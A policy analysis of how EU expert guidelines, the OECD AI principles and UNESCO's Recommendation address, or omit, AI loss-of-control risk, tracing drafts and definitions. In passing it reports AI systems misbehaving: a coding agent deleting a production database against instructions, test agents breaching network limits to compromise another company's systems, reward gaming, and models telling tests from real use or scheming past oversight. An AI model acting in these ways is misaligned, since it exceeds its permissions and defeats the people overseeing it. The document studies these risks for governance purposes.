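# How UNESCO, OECD and other intergovernmental AI instruments treat or omit loss-of-control risk

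## What loss of control means and how to read an official text for it

Loss of control means that people can no longer make an artificial intelligence (AI) system do what they want, or stop it from doing something else. It is one of the more disputed AI risks. Since 2019 governments have agreed dozens of texts on AI through UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture; the OECD, a club of mostly rich market democracies; the UN General Assembly; the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states; the European Union; the G7; and a series of international summits. Some of these texts address loss of control openly. Others focus on rights, fairness, culture and economic development, and either leave it out or touch on it so lightly that readers can disagree about whether they address it.

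Part of the trouble is that the phrase has no settled meaning.

### A working definition

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, defined loss of control as what happens when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. The definition appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's first brief. Because it includes the word "reliably", a system that obeys most of the time can still fall under it. The loss does not have to be permanent.

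Other definitions are narrower. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared a range of definitions and focused on two negotiated by large groups of experts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, refers to systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues applied both to a real case in which an AI coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the EU's definition, but it is not one under the report's, because people easily regained control. The UN panel's definition is much closer to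 the EU's.

The choice of definition affects conclusions. In February 2026, the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) judged that current systems posed no immediate loss-of-control risk. Seven months later, the UN panel announced that the main risk factors had come together in a real incident. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. A serious incident had happened in between, but the two groups were also using slightly different definitions of loss of control.

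### Agents, goals and the frontier

The worry centres on AI agents. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) defined an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools at its disposal. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent runs the code or sends the payment itself, so there may be no natural point for a person to step in.

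Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without improving their accuracy. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

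Words such as "goal" are disputed. The UN panel called them shorthand for observable behaviour, with no claim about minds. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the panel did not keep to its own disclaimer, and that talk of what agents want draws attention away from the companies that built and deployed those agents. The definition of loss of control does not depend on settling this dispute. It concerns only whether people could direct or stop the system, which someone can judge even if they think a model has no more purposes than a thermostat.

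Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models (those able to do a wide variety of tasks) at a given time. A rule for "frontier models" therefore covers different systems each year unless its drafters fix a threshold, and a fixed threshold goes out of date.

### Neighbouring dangers

Misuse is when a person intends harm and uses an AI system to help cause it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. If a criminal gang had ordered the same intrusion, it would have been misuse, and the remedy would have started with the gang.

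Ordinary malfunction is harder to separate from loss of control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as typical malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside failures like these, whereas the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) lists the two separately. The cause does not reliably distinguish them either, since Stix and colleagues argue that a "pure malfunction", with no misaligned goal behind it, could also lead to a loss of control. The more useful test is whether people can still intervene. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice until its operator corrects it has malfunctioned, but if the operator tries to correct it and cannot, the problem is more than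 an ordinary malfunction.

A state or a firm could also gain too much power through AI. In that case people still control the system, but too few of them do. A government that runs an obedient surveillance system over its whole population has not lost control of that system. The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* warns separately that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". A clause on surveillance or market power may therefore be urgent but have no bearing on whether anyone can stop the system.

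### Kinds of text and what force they have

The same sentence can bind a company on pain of a fine or bind nobody, depending on where it stands.

| Kind of text | Who adopts it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States negotiate and sign it, then ratify it at home | Binds the states that ratify | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU | Binds companies directly, with fines | EU AI Act (2024) |
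| Recommendation | The member governments of a standing body | Not binding, but governments expect one another to follow it up; UNESCO's constitution also requires members to report | OECD AI Principles (2019); UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) |
| General Assembly resolution | UN member states, by vote or consensus | Advises states; can create UN bodies | Resolution 79/325 (2025), which set up the scientific panel |
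| Declaration | Ministers or leaders who choose to join it | A political promise | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |
| Code of practice or conduct | Governments or appointed experts write it; companies choose whether to follow it | Voluntary, though signing the EU's code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) |
| Expert report | Its authors, in their personal capacity | None; others may cite it as evidence | The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) |

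Lawyers call recommendations and declarations soft law, meaning agreed texts that guide states but that no court can enforce. Soft law can matter a good deal because legislators copy from it and officials cite it to each other, but it can also have no effect. The United Nations advisory body on AI, which the Secretary-General appointed in 2023, complained that compliance with AI norms "often rests on voluntarism".

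Expert reports cause the most confusion because readers can easily mistake a warning from the UN panel for one from the UN itself. The panel's members sit as individuals, its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and its *Preliminary Report* carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations. Its publication does not mean that any government has agreed to anything, which may be one reason experts can write about loss of control more bluntly than diplomats do.

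### Why human oversight is a different subject

Official texts on AI often contain a passage on human oversight, meaning a requirement that people supervise an AI system and answer for its decisions. Most of these passages do not cover loss of control, though it is natural to read them as if they did.

A hospital might require a radiologist to approve every reading an AI system makes of a scan. This rule makes the radiologist responsible, and it works because the radiologist can look at the same scan, has time to do so, and can overrule the system. If the same rule covered an agent that takes several thousand steps overnight and can alter the logs its supervisor reads in the morning, someone would still be responsible and might still sign the form. But the rule would rest on an untested assumption that this person can supervise the agent.

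The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives reasons to doubt the assumption for agents. It judges that current oversight mechanisms do not robustly cover systems that only appear to comply with their training, that scheme towards their own goals, or that can tell when someone is testing them. It adds that having a human reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. No one has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations about when people must be able to intervene and what they must be able to reverse. One definition collected by Stix and colleagues, from the research organisation RAND, describes loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous system.

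On the other side, Tucker and colleagues argue that the law should focus on responsibility, because companies that must pay for harm will take more care, and because this approach does not depend on contested forecasts of catastrophe. They have a point about incentives, since a clause that makes somebody answerable can reduce the chance of a loss of control without mentioning one. But liability mostly takes effect after the harm, and the UN panel's brief, in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, raises the problem of losses too large for a single firm to cover. Making somebody answerable also does not provide a way to stop a system that nobody can currently stop.

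An override clause falls between the two. It requires that people be able to overrule, repair or shut down an AI system, whereas an oversight clause only assigns a duty. An override clause can still leave open what happens if the system works against the override.

### Five questions to put to a text

The questions asked of an official text have to be about its substance, because searching for the phrase "loss of control" is not enough. Stix and colleagues found that most of the works they reviewed never used the phrase, including some that described loss of control in detail, and they suspect that the term is too new. The phrase also has other meanings in other fields. In aviation, for example, it means an aircraft's departure from its intended flight path.

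1. Does the text name the system itself as a source of harm, apart from misuse? A warning about "malicious actors" does not count, and neither does a general reference to "risks of AI".
2. Does it name a mechanism, such as deception or evading oversight? Bengio names three conditions that together could cost people control: the system's goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its environment leaves it room to do so. A text that mentions any of these gives regulators something to look for. The environment is perhaps the easiest for a rule to reach, since it includes what a system has access to and what it has permission to do.
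3. How severe a harm does it contemplate?
4. Whom does it oblige to do what? "States should promote trustworthy AI" and "a developer must test for X before release" are both obligations in a loose sense, but only the second tells anyone what to do on Monday.
5. Who checks? The answer may be a regulator, an independent evaluator, the developer itself or nobody. Self-checking is weak here for a special reason. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so even an honest developer's results may mislead.

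Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three levels of severity. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and total, as in human extinction. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. The scale is good enough for sorting clauses, but it is rough. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios they extracted from 130 works were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic cost, and they used that estimate for both how bad an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. A text is not more accurate just because it covers worse outcomes. According to the UN panel's brief, some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible,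 others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

### The questions at work

Here are two invented clauses. The first is about oversight:

> Member States should ensure that AI systems remain under appropriate human oversight and that responsibility for their decisions always rests with a human being.

The second is about loss of control:

> Because a highly capable model could cause irreversible harm on a large scale without anyone intending it, a developer shall test before release whether the model can evade monitoring or resist shutdown. The developer shall not release the model until an independent evaluator confirms that people can stop it. If any attempt to stop the model fails, the developer shall report the failure to the national authority within 72 hours.

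The oversight clause never treats the AI system as a source of harm. It attributes anything that goes wrong to poor human supervision. It names no mechanism or level of severity, so the same words cover a wrongly refused loan and a crippled power grid. The clause addresses states, but "ensure" and "appropriate" leave the required action open. Nobody checks compliance, and a ministry could claim to have complied by publishing a guidance note.

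The second clause covers large, irreversible harm that the model causes without anyone intending it, and names two mechanisms, evading monitoring and resisting shutdown. The developer has to test the model, hold back its release and report. An independent evaluator checks the model before release, and a national authority receives reports of failures afterwards. These measures could still fail, for instance if the model behaves differently under test, but an outsider could at least find out whether the developer had complied.

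Small changes in wording can change the answers. If the oversight clause also said that operators "must be able to shut the system down at any time", it would become an override clause, with a definite answer to the fourth question but still none to the first. If the second clause were cut to "we note with concern that advanced AI may escape human control", it would still answer the first question but would lose the duties and the checks. Whether a clause is binding also depends on the kind of text it appears in. In a summit declaration, the full second clause would bind no developer, even with every "shall" in place. In a treaty, even the vague first clause could bind every state that ratified it, but only if its drafters changed "should" to "shall", because treaties use "shall" for obligations and "should" for encouragement.

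## 2018–2019: the EU expert guidelines and the first OECD principles

In spring 2019 the European Union and the OECD each published a general text on AI. The EU text came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), 52 people the European Commission had appointed in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines, then recommendations on policy and investment. The members were academics, company staff, lobbyists and campaigners rather than diplomats, and their guidelines are not binding. But EU legislators later drew on the guidelines, and two recitals of the AI Act cite them, as In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* points out. The group also published a draft, so readers can see which sentences on loss of control it later removed.

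### The December draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The draft derives five ethical principles from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties, then turns those principles into ten requirements and a checklist. The first chapter closes with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, the scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns".

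Loss of control comes under the fifth. The group observed that all current AI was specialised and needed human engineers "to precisely specify its targets". It also identified longer-term dangers that it called speculative, which might be very unlikely but could cause very great harm. One example was unsupervised, self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of system that can handle any type of task.

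A footnote explained how a self-improving system could go wrong. The system builds a more powerful successor, which builds another. Even if the designers carefully put human values into the original, nothing guarantees that its goals stay fixed from one generation to the next, so the later systems "might lose alignment with human values". The footnote is only a few lines long, but it treats the system itself as the source of harm and gives a mechanism, which most official texts of the next few years did not do.

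The draft's premise about current systems was weaker than it looked, because a harmless form of the misalignment it placed in the distant future already existed. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained on a boat-racing game by rewarding points. The agent learned to score more by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, and it never finished the race. Although the system was highly specialised, its engineers had still failed to specify what they wanted.

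In a note at the head of the section on critical concerns, the group recorded that its members had not reached agreement on the section. In a second note, it called the passage on the longer term "highly controversial" and asked the public for views. It added no extra note to the passage on weapons, where it backed a European Parliament resolution. That passage discusses human control, including military settings in which people give it up almost entirely. But choosing to give up control is a different problem from losing control of a system that was meant to stay under it.

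The consultation was due to close on 18 January (Commission press release, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Have your say*), but it ran until 1 February and drew more than 500 comments (European Commission, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2018).

### What was left in April

The group presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. It had kept the passage on longer-term concerns but shortened and moved it.

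| | Draft, December 2018 | Final, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | End of the first chapter, on ethical purpose | End of a closing part with examples of opportunities and concerns, after the checklist |
| Scenarios | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving AGI, in the main text | AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI", in a footnote |
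| How control might fail | A self-improving system might lose the values its designers gave it | Nothing |
| Response | Invest in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks; AGI research should meet safety conditions | Regular assessments, with no one assigned to make them |
| Disagreement | Two notes that the members had not agreed | A footnote: some members take these scenarios seriously, many others find them unrealistic |

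The final April version lists more scenarios than the draft. It adds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, but omits the draft's explanation of how alignment could fail. Someone who read only the final version would learn that a minority of the experts worried about superintelligence, but not what to look for in a system.

In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members of the group, reported that the long-term section had disappeared except for a footnote. This is a slight overstatement, since a short paragraph survived in the main text, but little of substance remained.

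### Human agency and oversight

The guidelines address control mainly under "human agency and oversight", the first of the seven requirements in the April version. Agency means that users should understand a system well enough to make their own decisions, and should not be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. The group offered three modes of oversight. One of the draft's examples, a system that processes medical claims and wrongly refuses one, helps to distinguish them.

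With a human *in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, so a clerk could stop each refusal before it went out. The group said that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. With a human *on the loop*, people can intervene while they design the system and then monitor it in operation. The insurer's staff would watch the refusal rate and investigate if it rose sharply. A human *in command* oversees the system's overall activity, including its social and economic effects, and decides when and how to use it. Managers might decide not to use it for cancer claims, to let clerks overrule it, or not to use it at all.

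The modes describe people's roles in relation to a system that is treated as fixed. The requirement does fairly well on the first of the previous section's five questions, whether the text treats the system itself as a source of harm. Oversight is meant to keep a system from undermining human autonomy or causing "other adverse effects", and neither requires a malicious user. However, the requirement names no mechanism by which a system could defeat its overseers. The most likely failure it covers is a person trusting the machine too much or being manipulated by it.

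The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI set no level of severity, but they do include a sliding scale. The December 2018 draft required more testing and stricter governance for systems with more autonomy. The April 2019 version tied these requirements to oversight instead, so that a system needs more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight over it. This is an improvement because it provides for cases where oversight is weak. However, it doesn't cover cases where testing is unreliable because the system behaves differently under test, and it doesn't specify a point on the scale at which a developer should stop.

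The guidelines are most specific about who must do what in the checklist at the back. It asks organisations whether they have a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether the procedure stops the process entirely, stops part of it, or hands control to a person. It also asks developers of self-learning or autonomous systems what extra controls they have put in place. The stop-button question comes close to an override clause, but a company may answer "no". Both versions of the guidelines also recommend a mechanism for fail-safe shutdown, in a passage on designing systems to withstand attack by hackers. The system is expected to resume work afterwards.

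Under the guidelines, organisations mostly check themselves. Outside audits are encouraged, and public authorities should be able to exercise oversight within their existing mandates, but no authority had a mandate to enforce the guidelines. The oversight modes also rest on the assumption that controls work. A paper from Spain's data-protection authority, AEPD (2025), lists the belief that human operators have appropriate means to override a system's decisions among the common mistaken assumptions about oversight. The paper is about ordinary automated decisions, so the assumption can fail even when a system does not resist being overridden.

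### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, gave the best-known account of how the text changed. He and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. According to Klöver and Fanta, they held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. In an op-ed published in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as the guidelines came out, Metzinger wrote that the red lines also included, in principle, the use of AI that people can no longer understand and control.

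According to Metzinger, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Then many industry members, along with others who wanted a more positive vision, insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well. He wrote that three of the lines vanished and the rest were watered down into "critical concerns". He had made the same complaint before publication, in slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March. Metzinger (2019) stated that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and that industry dominated the guidelines.

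The draft only partly supports this. Its first four critical concerns match the four items that Klöver and Fanta list almost exactly, so the "red lines" had already become "concerns" by December 2018. AI that people cannot understand or control never had its own heading. The closest item was the footnote on self-improving AGI, which covers a much narrower and more remote case.

There was also a reasonable argument against that line. The draft admits that explaining the behaviour of neural networks was "still an open challenge". On a strict reading, a ban on AI that people cannot understand would have covered a large share of the machine learning then in use, including systems that anyone could switch off. A ban only on AI that people cannot control would have been easier to defend. The public record does not show whether anyone in the group proposed separating control from understanding.

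Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, agreed with Metzinger about industry's role. She told Klöver and Fanta that the industry participants were keen to play down risks, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope. Pachl said Bonefeld-Dahl was responsible for getting "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The journalists counted 26 of the 52 members as coming from companies or their associations, and four as experts in ethics.

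The long-term passage had different opponents. Klöver and Fanta report that two of the group's ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to resign if it stayed. Floridi had argued in a 2016 essay that true AI was logically possible but utterly implausible. Dignum later co-wrote, with Tucker and Ericson, the 2026 criticism of the UN panel's talk of misalignment, so this argument has lasted at least seven years. Both had also helped write AI4People, the ethical framework from which the draft took its five principles, and the group could hardly have done without them. The testimony of two members makes "industry defused it" a reasonable summary of what happened to the red lines, but it does not describe well what happened to the passage on loss of control.

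Metzinger tended to treat the two as one. In a passage of his op-ed reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", but also called them a compromise that was nevertheless "the best in the world on the subject". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with him on passages that were left out of the final text. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his verdict that the normative substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Both men had lost an argument about their own drafting, which is a reason for some caution about their tone, but the two versions of the text support them on the substance.

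The April guidelines do keep one firm limit. An organisation that can find no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger acknowledged in his slides that such situations could exist. But the organisation itself decides whether it is in one. In June 2019, the group's second report addressed citizen scoring again and recommended banning mass-scale citizen scoring.

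The Commission did not publicly take a side. The draft carried a notice that it was not an official Commission document, and Mariya Gabriel, the Commissioner for the digital economy, said the guidelines were meant to keep AI in line with "our core values" and fundamental rights. On the day the final version came out, the Commission welcomed the guidelines and took up the seven requirements in its own communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (summarised for a German think tank in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, Gasparotti and Hoffmann 2019). A year later, in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and a fellow member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

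### The OECD principles of May 2019

The OECD's text has much more political weight than the EU expert guidelines because governments adopted it. An expert group of more than 50 people did the preparatory work, meeting four times between September 2018 and February 2019. On 22 May 2019 the OECD's 36 member countries adopted the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence, and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania joined them.

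It has two halves. The first sets out five principles for "AI actors", meaning those who play an active part in a system's life, including the organisations that deploy or operate it:

- 1.1: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- 1.2: human-centred values and fairness
- 1.3: transparency and explainability
- 1.4: robustness, security and safety
- 1.5: accountability

The second half advises governments on research funding, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international co-operation.

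Any treatment of loss of control would belong in principle 1.4, which has three parts. AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, so that they work appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. AI actors should keep data, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can analyse the results and answer questions about them. They should also manage risks continuously at every stage, including bias and risks to privacy, digital security and safety.

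This is the language of product safety, and it would suit a car or a lift. A product is judged by whether it works under the conditions its maker should have foreseen, and if it fails, the records help to establish why. Nothing in principle 1.4 prevents a government from arguing that an AI system which evades its operators poses an unreasonable safety risk. A text that names no technology also goes out of date slowly. But a regulator relying on principle 1.4 would have to supply the whole argument, because the text does not mention systems that pursue the wrong goal, deceive their testers or resist correction.

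The 2019 OECD principles did not contain an override clause, which the OECD added in its 2024 revision. The closest provision was in principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, which gave "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard. Human intervention there was meant to protect people affected by a decision, such as job applicants or borrowers. Principle 1.4 had no equivalent for stopping a system that had become dangerous.

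In the OECD principles, "unreasonable" is the only measure of a risk's severity. The duties apply to AI actors in general, according to their roles, and all are worded as "should". An OECD committee was to monitor how governments, rather than particular AI systems, followed the principles, and to report within five years. The principles have no equivalent of the EU expert guidelines' paragraph and footnote about more advanced AI.

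On 8 and 9 June 2019, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and annexed a set of AI principles to their statement. They copied the five OECD principles almost word for word and declared their support for them, but only "took note" of the OECD's advice to governments. At the end of the month, the G20 leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka, describing them as non-binding. Through the G20, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had joined the OECD recommendation, accepted the same safety wording, with the same gaps, as the United States and Europe.

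One of those gaps was in the definition of AI. The OECD's 2019 text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The European draft had similarly defined AI as systems that act to achieve a "given goal". Neither definition rules out accidents, but both imply that a system pursues the objective people gave it, which a misaligned system does not. The OECD dropped "human-defined" when it updated its definition in November 2023.

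## 2019–2021: the UNESCO Recommendation

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference told the Director-General to prepare a text on the ethics of AI within two years. All 193 UNESCO member states have a seat at the Conference, whereas 42 governments backed the OECD principles when they came out. The members adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in 2021, and UNESCO printed it the following year. Its 141 paragraphs cover subjects from endangered languages to toy robots, but not loss of control, although the first version contained a sentence about catastrophic harm from future AI.

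### How the text was made

In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online because of the pandemic and within about six weeks finished UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May. A public consultation from June to August drew more than 800 online responses, about 1,000 participants in meetings and workshops, and over 50,000 comments. The experts had only until early September to deal with these comments, and completed UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 7 September.

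Forty-eight member states then sent written comments, and UNESCO's secretariat worked them into a new draft in January and February 2021. Specialists nominated by governments negotiated this draft online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June, with 102 member states taking part. The United States, then not a UNESCO member, attended as an observer. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the April session covered only a very small part of the text. Delegates therefore spent another 12 days in informal talks, going through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

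The June session produced UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its provisions on control match those the General Conference adopted by acclamation on 23 November 2021, except in punctuation.

### The clauses on control, draft by draft

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on risks | Risks of "long-term AI", to "avoid catastrophic harms" | Safety and security risks of AI in general | As in September, with businesses sharing the task |
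| Safety standards | National and international standards for safety, but "measurable, testable" ones for transparency only | Testable standards for safety and transparency | As in September |
| Ceding control | People sometimes "have to share control" with AI | People sometimes "have to rely on" AI | People sometimes "choose to rely on" AI |
| Grave decisions | Nothing | A human has the final say on life and death | Also on decisions that are hard to reverse; as a rule, nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to AI |
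| Human oversight | It "should" always be possible to hold a person or legal entity responsible | It "must" be possible | Member states "should ensure" that it is possible |
| Proportionality | Do no more with AI than a legitimate aim requires | Adds "do no harm": assess risks and prevent harm | Adds a duty to justify using AI at all |
| Safety and security | Avoid "unintended harms" | Avoid "unwanted harms" | Also address, prevent and eliminate them |
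| Legal personality | None for AI systems | None | None |

The sentence on catastrophe was in the May version's principle on safety and security. The experts wanted continuous support for research into the risks of "different approaches to realize long-term AI". They did not define long-term AI, though they presumably meant systems far more capable than those of 2020. The sentence raised the possibility of a catastrophe but did not explain how one could happen, so it was less informative than the footnote on self-improving systems in the EU group's 2018 draft.

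UNESCO's experts removed the May draft's reference to the risks of long-term AI before governments sent in their written comments. The cover note to the September draft attributes the revisions in general to the consultation but gives no reason for this one. One innocent explanation is that a duty to study the risks of all AI already covers long-term AI, and the original phrase was clumsy. The revision also made member states responsible for the research, which the May sentence had assigned to nobody, and extended a call for "measurable, testable" standards from transparency to safety, arguably the most useful safety provision in the Recommendation. But when the EU group cut its own long-term passage, it kept a footnote recording that members disagreed, whereas UNESCO's adopted text contains no sign that its drafters ever considered catastrophic risk.

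The adopted text uses the word "control" for people's control over AI only in paragraph 36. In every version, humans decide whether to cede control "in limited contexts". The drafts first describe people as those who "have to share control", then as those who "have to rely on" AI, and finally as those who "choose to", and each change makes people sound more firmly in charge. The reason given for the clause also changed. In May it was a rule that the people who build and use AI should never let it replace ultimate human responsibility. From September onwards, it was that an AI system "can never replace" that responsibility, which is true as a matter of law however the system behaves.

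Paragraph 36 of the Recommendation covers only control that people choose to give up, as when a ministry lets software approve routine permits. It does not cover cases like the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI had decided to run the tests but nobody had decided that its agents could enter another company's systems.

The September draft gave humans the final say in life-and-death decisions. By June 2021, paragraph 26 also covered decisions "understood to have an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse". This is the most valuable addition, because irreversibility is a major part of the loss-of-control problem and the OECD principles of 2019 did not mention it. The rapporteur recorded no debate on the new wording, so it is unclear whether a government or the secretariat proposed it. A new sentence in paragraph 36 advises against ceding life-and-death decisions to AI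 "as a rule". That wording allows exceptions, which may be sensible, since an implanted defibrillator has to act faster than any doctor could.

The principle of proportionality expanded in a similar way. The May 2020 version limited the development and use of AI to what a legitimate aim requires, and required people to justify their choice of AI method. The September version added "do no harm", which called for a risk assessment and preventive measures wherever harm was possible. By June 2021, people also had to justify the choice to use AI at all. The same paragraph ruled out social scoring and mass surveillance, so 193 governments accepted in soft law a limit on scoring citizens that the EU's experts had struggled over two years earlier.

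The safety principle, in paragraph 27, sets a broad duty to prevent unwanted harm, including harm that nobody intended, throughout a system's life cycle, from research to disposal. The only remedy in the paragraph is better access to good-quality data for training and validating models. This would have helped with the coin-collecting agent described earlier, whose training lacked variety, but it would help less with a model that recognises when it is being tested.

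A few smaller edits also bear on loss of control. In May the experts had wanted people to be able to audit and trace AI systems, "especially autonomous ones", but that phrase was gone by September. By June 2021 the drafters had also cut a reference to harm to "humankind as a collective" and, in three places, replaced the "behaviour" of algorithms or AI systems with their "functioning". The last change fits the warning in paragraph 128 against describing AI in human terms. Tucker and colleagues gave a similar warning when they criticised the UN panel in 2026. But the change has a drawback, because a misaligned system can function exactly as its developers built it and still behave in a way that none of them wanted.

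Legal personality would allow an AI system to hold rights and duties in its own name, as a company does. All versions of the Recommendation reject it, on the ground that responsibility must always lie with a person or an existing legal entity. This mainly stops firms from blaming their software. It might also slightly limit what a system outside human control could do, since the system could not lawfully own property or sign contracts, but it would not hinder one that used somebody else's account.

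### What governments argued about

The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, recorded long disputes, almost all about rights, sovereignty and development. Iran and Russia wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights over local customs. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity". Iran sought a passage against economic sanctions, and Singapore worried that a clause on sharing code could harm cybersecurity. The United Kingdom asked where a paragraph on human interconnectedness came from, and learned that the experts had drawn on Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people are human through other people.

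UNESCO's rapporteur recorded no debate on loss of control, catastrophic harm or the ability to shut a system down. The closest recorded debate was about legal personality for AI systems. Delegates strongly agreed to refuse it, but Japan warned against ruling it out, because there was no international consensus and the question might matter in future.

This silence is limited evidence, because the report only summarises contested points and the chair admitted only amendments of high importance to the countries proposing them. The sentence on catastrophe had been removed more than seven months before the April session opened, so a government that wanted it would have had to propose it as new text, and there is no record that any did. Such a proposal might have met the objection that it fell outside UNESCO's mandate. Most delegates rejected the wording on sanctions because it concerned international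 law and security, which they considered beyond that mandate, and the first paragraph of the adopted text limits the whole Recommendation to issues within it.

### The five questions

The adopted text does not contain the terms "misalignment", "loss of control" or "catastrophic". "Existential" occurs once, in paragraph 17, which describes the environment as an "existential necessity" for humanity and other living beings. The verb "align" appears only in a passage about matching vocational training to the needs of industry. The text could still address loss-of-control risk in other words.

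The Recommendation treats AI systems themselves, apart from misuse, as a source of harm to some extent. Its preamble warns of biases that AI technologies "can embed and exacerbate", and the unwanted harms in paragraph 27 do not require a malicious user. In the cases it describes, however, the harm comes from poor data, poor design or careless use, and never from a system that works against its own operators.

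The Recommendation describes a clear mechanism for discrimination, in which stereotypes enter the training data and reappear in the results, and it says states should make developers disclose and combat them. It describes no comparable mechanism for loss of control, such as a system deceiving its testers or resisting correction. It mentions manipulation in a paragraph on robots and chatbots, but as something people might use AI to do.

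The Recommendation's duty to prevent harm ranges from "any harm" to harm to "society at large", without grading severity in between. The most severe outcomes it names are irreversible and life-and-death ones. Paragraph 26 ties these to particular decisions, such as a refused transplant, and its wording is hard to apply to a long chain of small actions.

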